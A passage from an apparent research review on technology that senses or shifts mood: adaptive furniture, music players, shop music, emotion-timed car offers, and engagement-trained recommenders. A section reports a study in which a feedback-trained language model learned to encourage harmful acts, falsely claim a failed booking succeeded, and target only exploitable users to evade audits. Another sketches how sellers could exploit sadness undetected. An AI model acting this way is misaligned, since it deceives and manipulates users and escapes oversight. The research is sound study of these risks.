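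The researchers conclude that the pleasant, lively music can soothe older people. They base this largely on a ratio of slower to faster brain waves, which they treat as a measure of fatigue and which was lowest for that clip. But someone who is less tired isn't necessarily calmer, and in the same paper they write that this clip easily sets off emotional fluctuations. A sofa designed around this conclusion might play exciting music to someone who was already agitated.

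The team also ran face-recognition software on images of the participants to check that the parts of the system could work together, but did not measure how accurately it recognised their emotions or test the sofa in their homes.

The title of Zhou and colleagues' preprint called the study a randomised controlled trial. The published title calls it a "cross-sectional experimental study", which is less likely to mislead. All participants heard every clip in random order, which is a sensible way to compare brain responses. But the researchers did not compare people who used the sofa with people who didn't, so a reader looking for trials of mood-regulating furniture could easily have mistaken the preprint for one.

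### Songs and lamps matched to a face

*An Adaptive System to Manage Playlists and Lighting Scenarios* describes a room that Altieri, Ceccacci and colleagues built to respond to faces. A webcam films the person, and software classifies the expression as neutral or as one of six emotions. The system then looks for a popular song that fits the emotion and the person's favourite genre, and sets the lamps to a colour that people associate with the emotion. The team had checked these associations in a survey of about 300 people.

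Thirty people tried the system. Each watched a 30-second film clip chosen to arouse a particular emotion, then spent 30 seconds with music and light that the system had selected. Afterwards, 73% thought the selection accurately matched their mood during the film.

This tests only recognition and matching, and only loosely. Nobody saw a randomly chosen combination of song and light, so it is hard to know how many people would have approved of one. The questionnaire results also don't show whether the room changed anyone's mood. The room was designed to reflect a mood, so a sad person would get a sad song and light in a colour associated with sadness. Some people find this comforting, but it might make others feel worse.

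Zhou and colleagues mention a similar prototype, the Magic Mirror Table, which reads faces and plays music or spoken sentences meant to influence the person's emotions. According to Yamauchi and colleagues, researchers have rarely tested the psychological effects of lighting that responds to faces or voices. A simple test would give half the participants light and music based on their own faces, and the other half light and music the system had chosen for somebody else. If both groups' moods improved equally, the camera would be unnecessary.

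### A music player guided by skin temperature

Janssen and colleagues, whose music player targets a bodily signal instead of estimating emotion, studied only three people but followed each for about six weeks. The three men, aged 22 to 27, listened through headphones at their desks in shared offices, with a temperature sensor taped to the little finger. Each had rated 400 songs from his own collection by how he expected them to make him feel. The researchers picked 27 of these, nine positive, nine negative and nine neutral, and he heard each one on nine different days.

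The program compared skin temperature in the last minute of each song with skin temperature in the last minute of the song before. It also corrected for the starting temperature, because warm skin tends to cool and cool skin to warm whatever is playing. From the nine corrected readings, it estimated how likely each song was to warm or cool that man's skin. This is a reasonable way to deal with ordinary office disturbances, such as coffee, emails and joking colleagues, because they should affect all the songs about equally in the long run.

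The player then made each man one playlist to cool his skin and another to warm it. By the fifth song, skin temperature was about one standard deviation lower with the cooling playlist than with the warming one. The men had given the cooling songs an average rating of 0.8 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the warming songs −0.4. Janssen and colleagues regard the test as a success because cooler skin had been associated with happier music in the laboratory.

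But the men gave the ratings before the experiment, so the ratings record what they expected to feel. The analysis includes no measure of mood before and after the playlists. Although the design is a closed loop, the researchers fixed the playlists in advance, so the player did not adjust its choices to new readings during this test.

In one session, the playlists had the opposite effect on a man's skin temperature. He described himself that day as very frustrated, sad and tense, and Janssen and colleagues suspect that the happy music annoyed him. They suggest starting with neutral music in such cases, or letting the user change the setting. Although this was only one session, the result is worrying because a player meant to improve people's moods most needs to work on bad days.

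In a later test, the player used skin conductance, and participants did report their mood. Eight office workers felt slightly more energetic after half an hour of songs chosen to raise conductance than after songs chosen to lower it. In other sessions, the player checked the readings after every song and tried to hold conductance steady. It chose songs meant to lower conductance almost 80% of the time, yet conductance rose about as much as it did with songs meant to raise it. One possible reason is that constant switching between very different songs was stressful.

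Skin temperature may also be an unreliable guide to mood. The University of Groningen (2012), in an article about Van der Zwaag's research on such players, reports that melancholy music lowers skin temperature. In the test with eight people, skin was also warmer with the more pleasant playlists. Janssen and colleagues, however, found higher temperatures with sad music. A player that assumed the wrong relationship would play sad songs when asked for cheerful ones, and the resulting change in skin temperature would register as success. Asking the listener from time to time would reveal the mistake.

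Ehrlich (2019) describes a more ambitious loop, in which a program continuously composes music in response to the listener's brain signals. The first study, with 11 people, tested only whether the program's music had the intended emotional effects. A pilot study then connected the program to listeners' brain signals.

### How much music and light do without sensors

Ordinary music affects mood too, so an adaptive system should do better than a fixed playlist. Several meta-analyses estimate how much music alone achieves. *Music listening and stress recovery in healthy individuals* (Adiasto, Beckers and colleagues, 2022) examined experiments that put people under stress in a laboratory and then gave them music, silence or another sound. It also cites an earlier meta-analysis of 104 trials, many in medical settings. *Psychological effects of music listening habits on emotional wellbeing and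 cognitive performance* (Liwen Liu, 2026) combined studies of healthy adults with studies of people with conditions such as dementia. *Music-based interventions for acute and short-term anxiety in nursing students* covers a narrower group.

The table gives average benefits, with figures in standard deviations.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Benefit of music |
|---|---|---|
| Adiasto and colleagues | 14, with 706 people | 0.15 for recovery from stress (95% interval −0.21 to 0.52) |
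| The earlier analysis they cite | 104 | 0.38 for bodily measures of stress, 0.55 for psychological ones |
| Liu | 16 on listening, not all measuring mood | Small to moderate for anxiety and depressive symptoms |
| *Music-based interventions for acute and short-term anxiety in nursing students* | 9, with 650 people | 0.31 for anxiety (95% interval 0.04 to 0.58) |

With a benefit of 0.15, the average listener would recover better than about 56% of people who had no music, and with a benefit of 0.55, better than about 71%. The experiments that Adiasto and colleagues collected most resemble an evening at home after a bad day, and they show no clear benefit. The larger effects come mostly from patients, who often start with more anxiety, and some of the trials included sessions with a trained music therapist.

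The result for nursing students is uncertain. A stricter calculation gives an interval that just includes no effect, and all nine trials were at high risk of bias. The estimated range for the true effect in a new setting runs from a large fall in anxiety to a moderate rise. Participants also knew whether they were listening to music, so some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers wanted.

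Adiasto and colleagues found signs that the benefit of music depends partly on who chooses it, but had too few studies to be sure. One theory is that choosing a song restores some of the sense of control that stress takes away. If so, songs that a home chooses automatically would help less, even if they were well chosen.

In *A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression*, Venkatesan, Demetriou and colleagues (2026) examined 22 commercial music products that refer to science in their publicity. They consider the general evidence for music substantial, but the evidence about these products too limited to judge how well they work in everyday life. The lead author works for Universal Music Group, which makes the caution about the products more credible.

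Evidence about light is hard to apply to the living room. Doctors treat winter depression with very bright light, typically about 10,000 lux for half an hour in the morning, while a living room in the evening may have only one or two hundred lux. A lamp that turns from white to orange may not get any brighter, so the success of bright-light treatment is not evidence that coloured lamps improve mood. In cars, coloured light calmed some drivers and distracted others. A good experiment at home would vary colour and brightness separately.

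### Living with such a system

The Osaka session lasted about 45 minutes, excluding preparation, and Altieri's demonstration took one minute, so neither could show the effects of living for years in a home that tries to change people's moods.

Songs are likely to lose their effect with repetition. Van der Zwaag told the University of Groningen that the player would detect from the listener's bodily reactions when a cheerful song had stopped working. How soon it does so depends on how the program weighs old readings. The program by Janssen and colleagues gives every reading of a song equal weight. If a song cooled someone's skin on the first nine hearings and then stopped working, the program would still estimate a roughly 75% chance of it working after three failures. Giving recent readings more weight would help, but a single cup of coffee could then skew its estimates more easily. Janssen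 and colleagues recognise that listeners get used to music and that a practical player would need variety.

People may also come to depend on the system. Someone who falls asleep every night to light and sound that the bedroom has adjusted to her may find it hard to sleep in a hotel. This needn't be a serious problem, since people can also sleep badly without their own pillows. The dependence would matter more if she felt worse without the system than she did before she owned it, because she would then need it partly to undo an effect of using it.

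Another risk is that people lose practice at managing their own emotions. A person who gets a soothing song at the first sign of irritation has fewer chances to work out why she is irritated, or to wait for the feeling to pass. But a calm evening might give her the patience to deal with the problem the next day. *Emotional regulation and music engagement*, a meta-analysis of 46 studies with 3,740 people, associates music programmes with better emotion regulation, though most of the evidence is of moderate quality. Many of these programmes involved therapy or making music, so people were actively practising, which they don't have to do when a lamp changes colour by itself.

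Liu's review reaches a similar conclusion. Listening to more music isn't consistently linked to better wellbeing. The link is stronger for deliberately using music to manage emotions. Listening to music while brooding or avoiding problems tends to go with worse mental health. These are correlations, and people who are already doing well may use music more deliberately. Still, they are a reason for caution about the player that the University of Groningen describes, which would keep playing suitable songs to a melancholy listener who wanted to stay melancholy. Although the listener chose that mood, he might not endorse the choice after a month.

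Researchers could test whether people come to depend on an automatic system and lose practice at managing their own moods by randomly giving some households the system and others the same lamps and music with ordinary controls. After six months, they would switch off the automatic functions and compare how well people in both groups recovered from everyday annoyances over the following weeks. Results from the first few days would probably be misleading, because almost anyone is irritated when a familiar device stops working.

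## Experiments on whether mood changes choices

A car can calm a driver without changing her decisions. The offer case assumed that calmer drivers buy more warranties, and any seller who tries to change moods relies on a similar link between mood and buying. Psychologists test the link with incidental emotion, which is emotion unrelated to the decision. For example, they make people sad or disgusted and then ask them to put a price on something. Marketing researchers use a rougher method. They change the music or scent in a shop and measure sales.

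### Sadness, disgust and a set of highlighters

Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (2004), recruited 199 people, mostly students, for what looked like two unrelated studies. In the first, each person watched one of three film clips, which showed the death of a boy's mentor, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish swimming around the Great Barrier Reef. People who saw the sad or disgusting clip also wrote about how they would feel in that situation. The second study used a set of highlighter pens. Half the people already had the set, and made 28 choices between keeping it and selling it for amounts from $0.50 to $14. The others chose between receiving the set and receiving the same amounts. The researchers then carried out one of each person's choices, picked at random, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

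People who had watched the fish asked $4.80 on average to sell their pens, but valued the pens at only $3.70 if they didn't own them. Economists call this common gap the endowment effect. Disgust lowered both prices and removed the gap. Sadness lowered the selling price but raised the value people put on pens they didn't own, which reversed the gap. Lerner and colleagues suggest that disgusted people want to get rid of things and take nothing new in, while sad people want to change their circumstances, which they can do by selling or acquiring things.

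The test was well designed. People's own reports confirmed that the clips had produced the intended emotions, and nobody guessed that the clips were supposed to affect the prices. But sad people's higher valuation of the pens, the result that matters most to a seller, was also the weakest. Its test value was 1.98, just short of the 2.00 needed for significance at the 5% level. People also chose between two gifts, so nobody had to spend their own money.

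Sadness and disgust are both unpleasant, but they moved this valuation in opposite directions. A seller could not predict the direction from a car's estimate of valence alone.

Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, repeated the comparison between sadness and a neutral state with 111 students, different films and an insulated water bottle. Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 and neutral students at $5.35, a difference of 20% that was just statistically significant. Pooling this result with that of the original study gave an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.77.

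Half the students could eat buttered popcorn during the film, because the researchers expected a treat to weaken the effect of sadness. The popcorn made no significant difference. Among the students without popcorn, whose session was most like the original, sadness raised the price by only $0.61, or about 0.23 standard deviations. That is roughly half the original effect, and with so few people it could easily be due to chance. The two experiments also share an author, so a large replication by an independent team would be more informative than the pooled figure.

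Cryder, Lerner and colleagues found in *Misery is not miserly* (2008) that sadness raised spending only when people were focused on themselves. If that is right, a sad driver thinking about her sister's illness might pay no more than usual. Some other findings about incidental emotion have not held up in larger tests. Kugler, Noussair and Hatch repeated three published experiments in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, with 1,239 people in total, and found no effect of disgust on unethical behaviour. This doesn't refute the result about highlighters, which concerned pricing rather than cheating, but it is a reason not to rely on one or two small studies.

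### Slow music and shop sales

R.E. Milliman published the best-known experiment on shop music in 1982. *Effects of Music on Consumer Behavior* describes how Milliman compared slow music, fast music and no music in a supermarket. Shoppers moved more slowly when the music was slow, and sales were 38.2% higher than with fast music.

Milliman measured walking pace and daily sales but not mood. The simplest explanation is that people who walk slowly past the shelves see more things to buy. If so, we can learn little about cars from the experiment, because a calmer driver doesn't see more warranties for sale. The 38% difference in sales is also suspiciously large. According to *It is all in the mix* (Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2011), Milliman did not report adjusting for outside influences such as the weather.

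Knoferle and colleagues ran an experiment in three Swiss department stores. They varied the tempo of the music and whether it was in a major key or a minor one, which Western listeners tend to hear as sad. When the music was in a minor key, the stores sold 12% more with slow music than with fast music. Tempo made almost no difference to sales when the music was in a major key.

Walking pace alone can't easily explain this, because slow cheerful music should also have slowed people down. The researchers offer two explanations that involve mood. Sad music may have made shoppers sad and therefore readier to buy, as in the experiment with the highlighters. Or shoppers may have enjoyed slow minor music more than fast minor music because it is a more familiar combination. Nobody asked the shoppers how they felt, so we can't tell whether they bought more because the music made them feel worse or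 because it made them feel better.

It is also possible that the music had little to do with the result. All three stores played the same music on the same day, and the experiment covered 12 days, so each combination of tempo and key was played on only three days. The analysis used hourly takings from 60 checkouts and adjusted for the week, the day of the week and the weather. But if something else, such as a local event, brought in customers on one of those days, its effect would have looked like an effect of the music at every checkout.

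In *Background Music in Retail*, Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman (2025) largely avoided this problem by randomising shops instead of days. For six weeks, a Dutch beauty chain played slow music in 70 of its shops and fast music in the other 70. The researchers had balanced the two groups by type of shop and the previous year's sales. Total sales were slightly lower with slow music, but chance could easily explain the difference. The data are compatible with slow music raising sales by several per cent, but not by 38%.

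Slow music significantly raised a figure for sales to members of the chain's loyalty programme, which the chain calls "member sales participation". Krywuczky and colleagues had predicted a stronger effect on regular customers, and suggest that regulars come to associate the shop with its music or are more inclined to browse. But the figure was higher in the kinds of shop that sold less overall, so it seems to be a share of sales rather than an amount. If so, it may have risen because other customers bought less, even if members bought nothing extra.

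This trial is the closest of these experiments to the offer case because it used slow music, which the car plays to calm its driver. The results give a seller little encouragement, though the trial didn't measure whether the customers were calmer.

Music can also change what people buy by reminding them of something. Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which University of Leicester researchers displayed French and German wines in a supermarket and alternated French and German music for two weeks. On French days, shoppers bought 40 bottles of French wine and eight of German. On German days, they bought 12 French and 22 German. The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in French wine's share of the bottles sold from 83% to 35%. Mood is also an unlikely cause, since being cheerful gives shoppers no clear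 reason to prefer one country's wine. The Association for Psychological Science's *Background Music Influences Buying Behavior* reports a later study based on the idea that music brings associated things to mind, so German music might make people think of beer and bratwurst.

### Reviews of music, scent and light

Reviews that pool many experiments find small average effects. Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, in *Calibrating 30 years of experimental research*, combined 66 studies of music, scent and colour with 15,621 people. The outcome closest to buying was "behavioural intentions", which mixed actual spending with what people said they would do. It correlated 0.130 with the presence of music and 0.054 with scent. This means the average shopper in a place with music scored higher than about 60% of shoppers in a place without it, and the average shopper in a scented place scored higher than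 about 54% of those in an unscented one. Warm colours did no better or worse than cool ones.

The same review's figures allow an indirect check on whether pleasure explains the effect. If music influenced intentions only by pleasing people, its correlation with intentions would equal its correlation with pleasure multiplied by the correlation between pleasure and intentions, so it could not exceed the correlation with pleasure. But music's correlation was 0.130 with intentions and 0.098 with pleasure. This only hints that music also works in other ways, because the margins of error overlap and the figures come from partly different studies. Scent's correlations were 0.093 with pleasure and 0.054 with intentions, so pleasure could explain its effect on intentions. Roschk and colleagues did not themselves test whether music or scent works through pleasure.

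Unpublished failures could have inflated all these averages, because only two of the 66 studies included were unpublished. Roschk and colleagues calculated how many missing studies with no effect it would take to make each result non-significant. For music and intentions the number was 314, well above their threshold of 105, but for scent it was 129 against a threshold of 115. This test is weak because it doesn't estimate how much the missing studies would shrink an effect. The two scent studies in service businesses such as restaurants had an average correlation of 0.342, compared with 0.041 in the 17 from shops, so a couple of striking results can give a misleading impression of what scent does.

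In *Delivering an Optimal In-Store Shopping Experience with Scent*, Roschk and Hosseinpour (2019) use their own larger meta-analysis, *Pleasant Ambient Scents*, to predict that a pleasant scent will raise spending by 3% on average and by 23% in the most favourable conditions. A pleasant scent can also reduce spending. *A meta-analytic comparison of scent effect between retailing and hospitality* (2024) also found positive average effects in both industries.

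*Beauty in the eyes of the beholder* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.22 between lighting and shopping outcomes overall. Across all the aspects of shop design it covered, the correlation was 0.32 for intentions but 0.22 for approach behaviour, such as staying and browsing. People seem to overstate how much a nicer shop would change their behaviour, which is a reason to give less weight to studies that measure only intentions.

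### Weather and the choice of a car

Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that the weather at the time of purchase affected what people bought. Buyers were more likely to choose convertibles on warm, sunny days and four-wheel drive when it snowed, even though they would own the car in all seasons. This suggests that a passing mood may influence even a car purchase.

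Buyers don't choose the weather, so unusual weather works almost like a randomised experiment. The sales records contain no information about mood. Busse and colleagues instead discuss errors of prediction, such as projection bias, in which people assume that their future wants will resemble their present ones. Projection bias fits the pattern better than mood does, because sunshine that cheered people up might increase sales of every kind of car, but it wouldn't explain why people buy more four-wheel drives when it snows. A company could exploit this error by advertising convertibles on warm days, without sensing or changing anyone's feelings.

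| Study | What varied | Mood measured | Effect on choices | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner and colleagues | Film clip, at random | Yes | Sadness raised the value of pens people didn't own, disgust lowered it | Chance, for sadness |
| Garg and colleagues | Film clip, at random | Yes | Sadness raised the value of a bottle by 20% | Chance |
| Milliman | Tempo of music | No | 38% more sales with slow music | Walking pace |
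| Knoferle and colleagues | Tempo and key, by day | No | 12% more sales with slow music in minor keys | Other events on those days |
| Krywuczky and colleagues | Tempo, by shop at random | No | No clear change in total sales | Not applicable |
| Busse and colleagues | Weather, naturally | No | More convertibles in warm weather | Poor predictions of future wants |

The two laboratory experiments are the only ones in the table that measured mood, and they are also the furthest from ordinary shopping.

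### Personal, timed and repeated influence

Music might influence a driver more than a shopper, because a car can choose songs for one person while a shop plays the same song to everyone. *Effects of music in service environments* (Herrington, 1996) found that tempo and volume had no observable effect on supermarket shoppers, but that how much they liked the music affected both the time and the money they spent. A car that knows its driver's playlists can nearly always play something she likes. However, liking the music may not have caused the spending, since people who like a supermarket's music may differ in other ways from people who don't.

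A seller who wants to profit from a mood has to make it strong enough. In the water bottle experiment, the sad film moved ratings of sadness by about half the scale. In the BMW experiment by Hassib and colleagues, blue light moved drivers' ratings of valence by about a twentieth of the scale. The two scales measure different feelings, but if the effect on prices shrank in proportion, the extra $1.07 that sad students would give up for the bottle would become about 11 cents.

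Waiting until the driver is already sad avoids this problem, because real sadness can be as strong as any that a film produces, but the car has to detect it. Suppose its sadness detector is as accurate as the anger detector in the earlier example, where 30% of alarms were correct. Offers shown after an alarm would reach a sad driver 30% of the time, compared with about 1% for offers shown at other moments. If everyday sadness has the same effect as sadness induced in the laboratory, the average gain from timing offers this way would be about 30 cents on a $5.35 bottle, or 6%.

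Gains this small can still be worth having. Suppose a million drivers each see 100 offers a year and accept 2% of them. If timing raised the acceptance rate by a relative 3%, to 2.06%, the company would make 60,000 extra sales a year, or one for every 17 drivers. No driver could notice that, and anyone trying to prove the significant harm that European law requires would have little evidence. The company could test for the effect by comparing two groups of about 870,000 offers each, which would take about a week and give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A university laboratory with 100 volunteers would almost certainly miss it, so small public experiments that find no effect are not strong evidence that companies can't profit from one.

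Daily repetition could strengthen or weaken the effect. The software would learn which songs and moments suit each driver, but she might tire of the songs, or notice that she keeps buying things on bad days and become more careful. Giving her more control might also weaken the effect. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which sad people ate less comfort food after researchers gave them an active choice. They suspect that sadness affects decisions because it makes people feel helpless. If they are right, a car that asks a sad driver what she would like to hear may sell her less than one that chooses for her.

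To test offers timed to emotion, researchers would have to randomise the timing. People might buy more when the software classes them as sad only because they are sad mostly in the evening, when they have more time to shop. Each time the software detected sadness, the car could choose at random whether to show the offer at once or hold it until the same hour on a day when the driver seemed content. It could also choose at random whether to play music meant to deepen the mood first. The drivers would also have to report their feelings now and then, since otherwise a rise in sales might be due to the song's associations or the hour, as it may have been in the shops. Returns and cancellations over the following month would help show whether people still wanted what they had bought once the mood had passed.

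## Models and field experiments on systems that choose content

A streaming service, unlike a shop, can record how long each listener stays and adjust its choices for that person. Many systems that choose content learn this way from engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks or minutes listened. These systems may change their users even if nobody designed them to.

In an invented example, a service has two playlists for a woman who has just come home from work. The calming one keeps her listening for 40 minutes today and 40 tomorrow. The brooding one keeps her listening for 35 minutes today but worsens her mood, so she listens for 55 minutes tomorrow. A program that maximizes today's listening time picks the calming playlist, by 40 minutes to 35, but one that maximizes the total over both days picks the brooding one, by 90 to 80. The second program makes this choice using only listening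 times, although nobody at the company intended to sadden her.

The brooding playlist can score higher even if the program counts tomorrow's minutes for less than today's. If a minute tomorrow counts as a fraction g of a minute today, the brooding playlist scores higher when 35 + 55g is more than 40 + 40g, that is, when g is above one third. If she stays low and keeps listening for 55 minutes a day, the brooding playlist leads by 15n − 20 minutes after n days, or 85 minutes after a week.

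The example depends on the assumption that a worse mood makes people listen longer. Only evidence from real users can show whether that is true, but theory and simulations can show what a program would do if it were.

### Planning further ahead

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem mathematically. In standard reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns rewards never changes. The paper lets the rule depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the program's actions change that state. In simplified notation, a program trained on engagement maximises

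r(θ₁, a₁) + r(θ₂, a₂) + … + r(θ_H, a_H)

Here a₁ is the program's first action, θ₁ is the person's state at that moment, and r is the resulting engagement. H is the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the program adds up engagement. If the program makes a listener sad and she listens for 55 minutes, the sum includes those minutes with no deduction for her sadness.

In one of the paper's examples, a program can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first one, so the program loses 100 points, but seeing it makes him a believer, and the program gains 100 points for each one after that. Its total is back to zero after two steps, so if it plans over more than two steps, its best plan is to convert him.

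The paper also proves a general result for a simple case, in which a person can change once and never change back. Suppose the program could get more reward per step in the long run from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal plan changes the person, because the gain recurs at every later step and eventually outweighs the one-time loss from making the change.

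Shortening the horizon is an obvious remedy. This removes any influence that takes longer than the horizon to achieve or pay off, but it can encourage other kinds. Suppose the music service adds a third playlist, of catchy songs that are hard to switch off and the listener is sick of by the next day.

| Playlist | Minutes today | Minutes tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calming | 40 | 40 | 80 |
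| Brooding | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Catchy | 50 | 20 | 70 |

A program that counts one day now picks the catchy playlist, one that counts two days still picks the brooding one, and neither picks the calming one. Carroll and colleagues' equivalent of the catchy playlist is clickbait, which brings clicks today but reduces trust later. They report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer time horizons.

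### Which version of the person to serve

Changing how far ahead the program plans doesn't settle what it should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment of the program's actions counts.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to turn her into someone who is easier to engage |
| The person at the end | The program may do anything to her that she will later approve of |
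| The person at the start | She may get stuck with views she would have outgrown |
| The person she would have become without the program | The program can't help her improve on that |
| The person at each moment, if the program doesn't change how she develops | There may be almost nothing the program can do |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Clickbait |
| A version of her that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide who she should be |
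| Every version of her that could exist, each of which must be at least as well off as without the program | The versions may agree on nothing, so the program does nothing |

The listener might reject a week of brooding songs on Monday and welcome it by Friday, so the same playlist can be good under one of these objectives and bad under another. The last objective in the table may be more practical for moods than for beliefs. Bob the believer wants more conspiracy theories, but most people who feel low would like to feel better, so the listener might agree on both Monday and Friday that the service shouldn't prolong her sadness. Someone who wants to stay melancholy for an evening would be an exception.

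The paper tests its objectives only on small invented examples. In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained programs to recommend content to simulated users. The simulation represented preferences and content as directions on a circle, and users engaged more with content that lay closer to their preferences. Their preferences gradually shifted towards the content they expected to see. Users whose preferences lay in some directions also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

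A program trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards one of these directions and scored 7.49 for engagement, 31% more than the 5.71 scored by a program that considered only the next step. The researchers also scored the chosen items by the preferences that users had started with, and the long-term program scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. The long-term program had therefore raised engagement with content that would not have appealed to users at the start. The short-term program shifted preferences in the same direction, but less.

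To address this, the researchers changed the reward. The program still earned points for engagement, but it also earned them for choosing things that would have appealed to the user's original preferences and to those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The score by original preferences rose to 6.21, while engagement fell to 5.28, 30% below what the unrestricted program achieved. The researchers call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably not accept it.

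The new reward applied at every step. This matters in the playlist example because a single 60-minute deduction for saddening the listener would deter the program for only five days. From the sixth day on, the brooding playlist's lead would exceed it.

Nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly, so the team also trained a neural network to estimate them from past choices. The network ranked the programs in the right order but scored them too high. When the team trained the unrestricted program on users simulated by this network, the network gave it a combined score of 7.17, although the program's true score was 3.36.

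Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up in which a recommender would benefit from influencing users, so the simulation doesn't show how often commercial recommenders do this. Their remedy would also need adapting for mood. It treats a listener's move away from brooding songs the same as a move towards them, so a service would lose points for helping someone out of a bad month.

### Language models that learn from approval

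A talking assistant can learn from users' approval as well as from how long they use it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in repeated rounds. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and each round made the kinds of answers they rated highly more likely.

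In one setting, the model acted as a therapist. Simulated users told it they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. Within a few rounds it was encouraging them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

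The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Even if a model misbehaved with all of these users, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the behaviour.

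Harmful behaviour appeared even with a short horizon. Each therapy conversation was a single exchange, so approval came immediately. In exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase, and Williams and colleagues attributed this to unstable training.

Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying but tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

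No real users took part, and the researchers built the exploitable feedback into the simulation. The results are still a warning for anyone planning to train a home assistant on its owners' approval. Such an assistant might give most households sensible advice but tell one lonely resident that there is no need to call anyone.

### Removing emotional posts on Facebook

In the experiment that Sunstein cites as manipulative, Facebook tested whether a feed can change how its users feel. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company changed the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. For one group, software left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another it left out some that contained negative words. It removed between 10% and 90% of these posts,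 depending on the person. For two control groups, it removed a similar number of posts at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words and fewer negative ones. Even the largest effect was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations.

The experiment also measured words instead of feelings. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a joke out of tact while feeling as cheerful as before.

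Another result is more relevant to the playlist example. People wrote 3.3% less when Facebook removed positive posts from their feeds, but only 0.3% less when it removed negative ones. A program rewarded for getting people to write would therefore have done better, at least that week, by keeping the positive posts.

Facebook didn't ask anyone for specific consent or let anyone opt out. It relied on the data policy that people accept when they open an account. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided that its ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the American rules on research with human subjects, but was concerned that the experiment might not have fully respected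 the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied an ordinary commercial feed, Twitter's. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

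The ranked tweets made people angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly sadder (0.09), more anxious (0.12) and happier (0.12). The researchers had expected less anger and sadness, since a company presumably wants people to enjoy themselves and come back. The ranking seems to have favoured tweets that arouse strong feelings, above all anger. These results give little support to the idea that engagement favours sadness in particular.

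Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so time spent is a poor guide to what people would choose on reflection.

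Re-ranking the tweets by what people said they wanted led to less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, but also to fewer tweets from the other side of politics. The last effect may be a serious drawback in a news feed, but it matters less for a music service that asks people what they want to hear.

More recent research also finds that these feeds depart from what people say they care about. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that, in a study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter), the recommended feed was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with users' stated values than posts that matched them. Northwestern University (2026) reports that engagement-based ranking on Bluesky, a smaller rival, increased moral outrage in people's feeds during the weeks around the 2024 American election.

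### Re-ranking feeds in everyday use

Rating tweets one by one in a survey is different from scrolling through them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the feeds that people actually used. *Science* published the work in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

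In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension for a field experiment. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or disregard for democracy. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down the feeds of one group and added about 11 a day to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

People rated how they felt on a scale from 0 to 100 in short surveys in the feed. Among people shown fewer hostile posts, anger was 5.1 points lower than in the control group and sadness was 3.7 points lower. Among people shown more of them, anger was 5.1 points higher and sadness was 4.4 points higher. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt.

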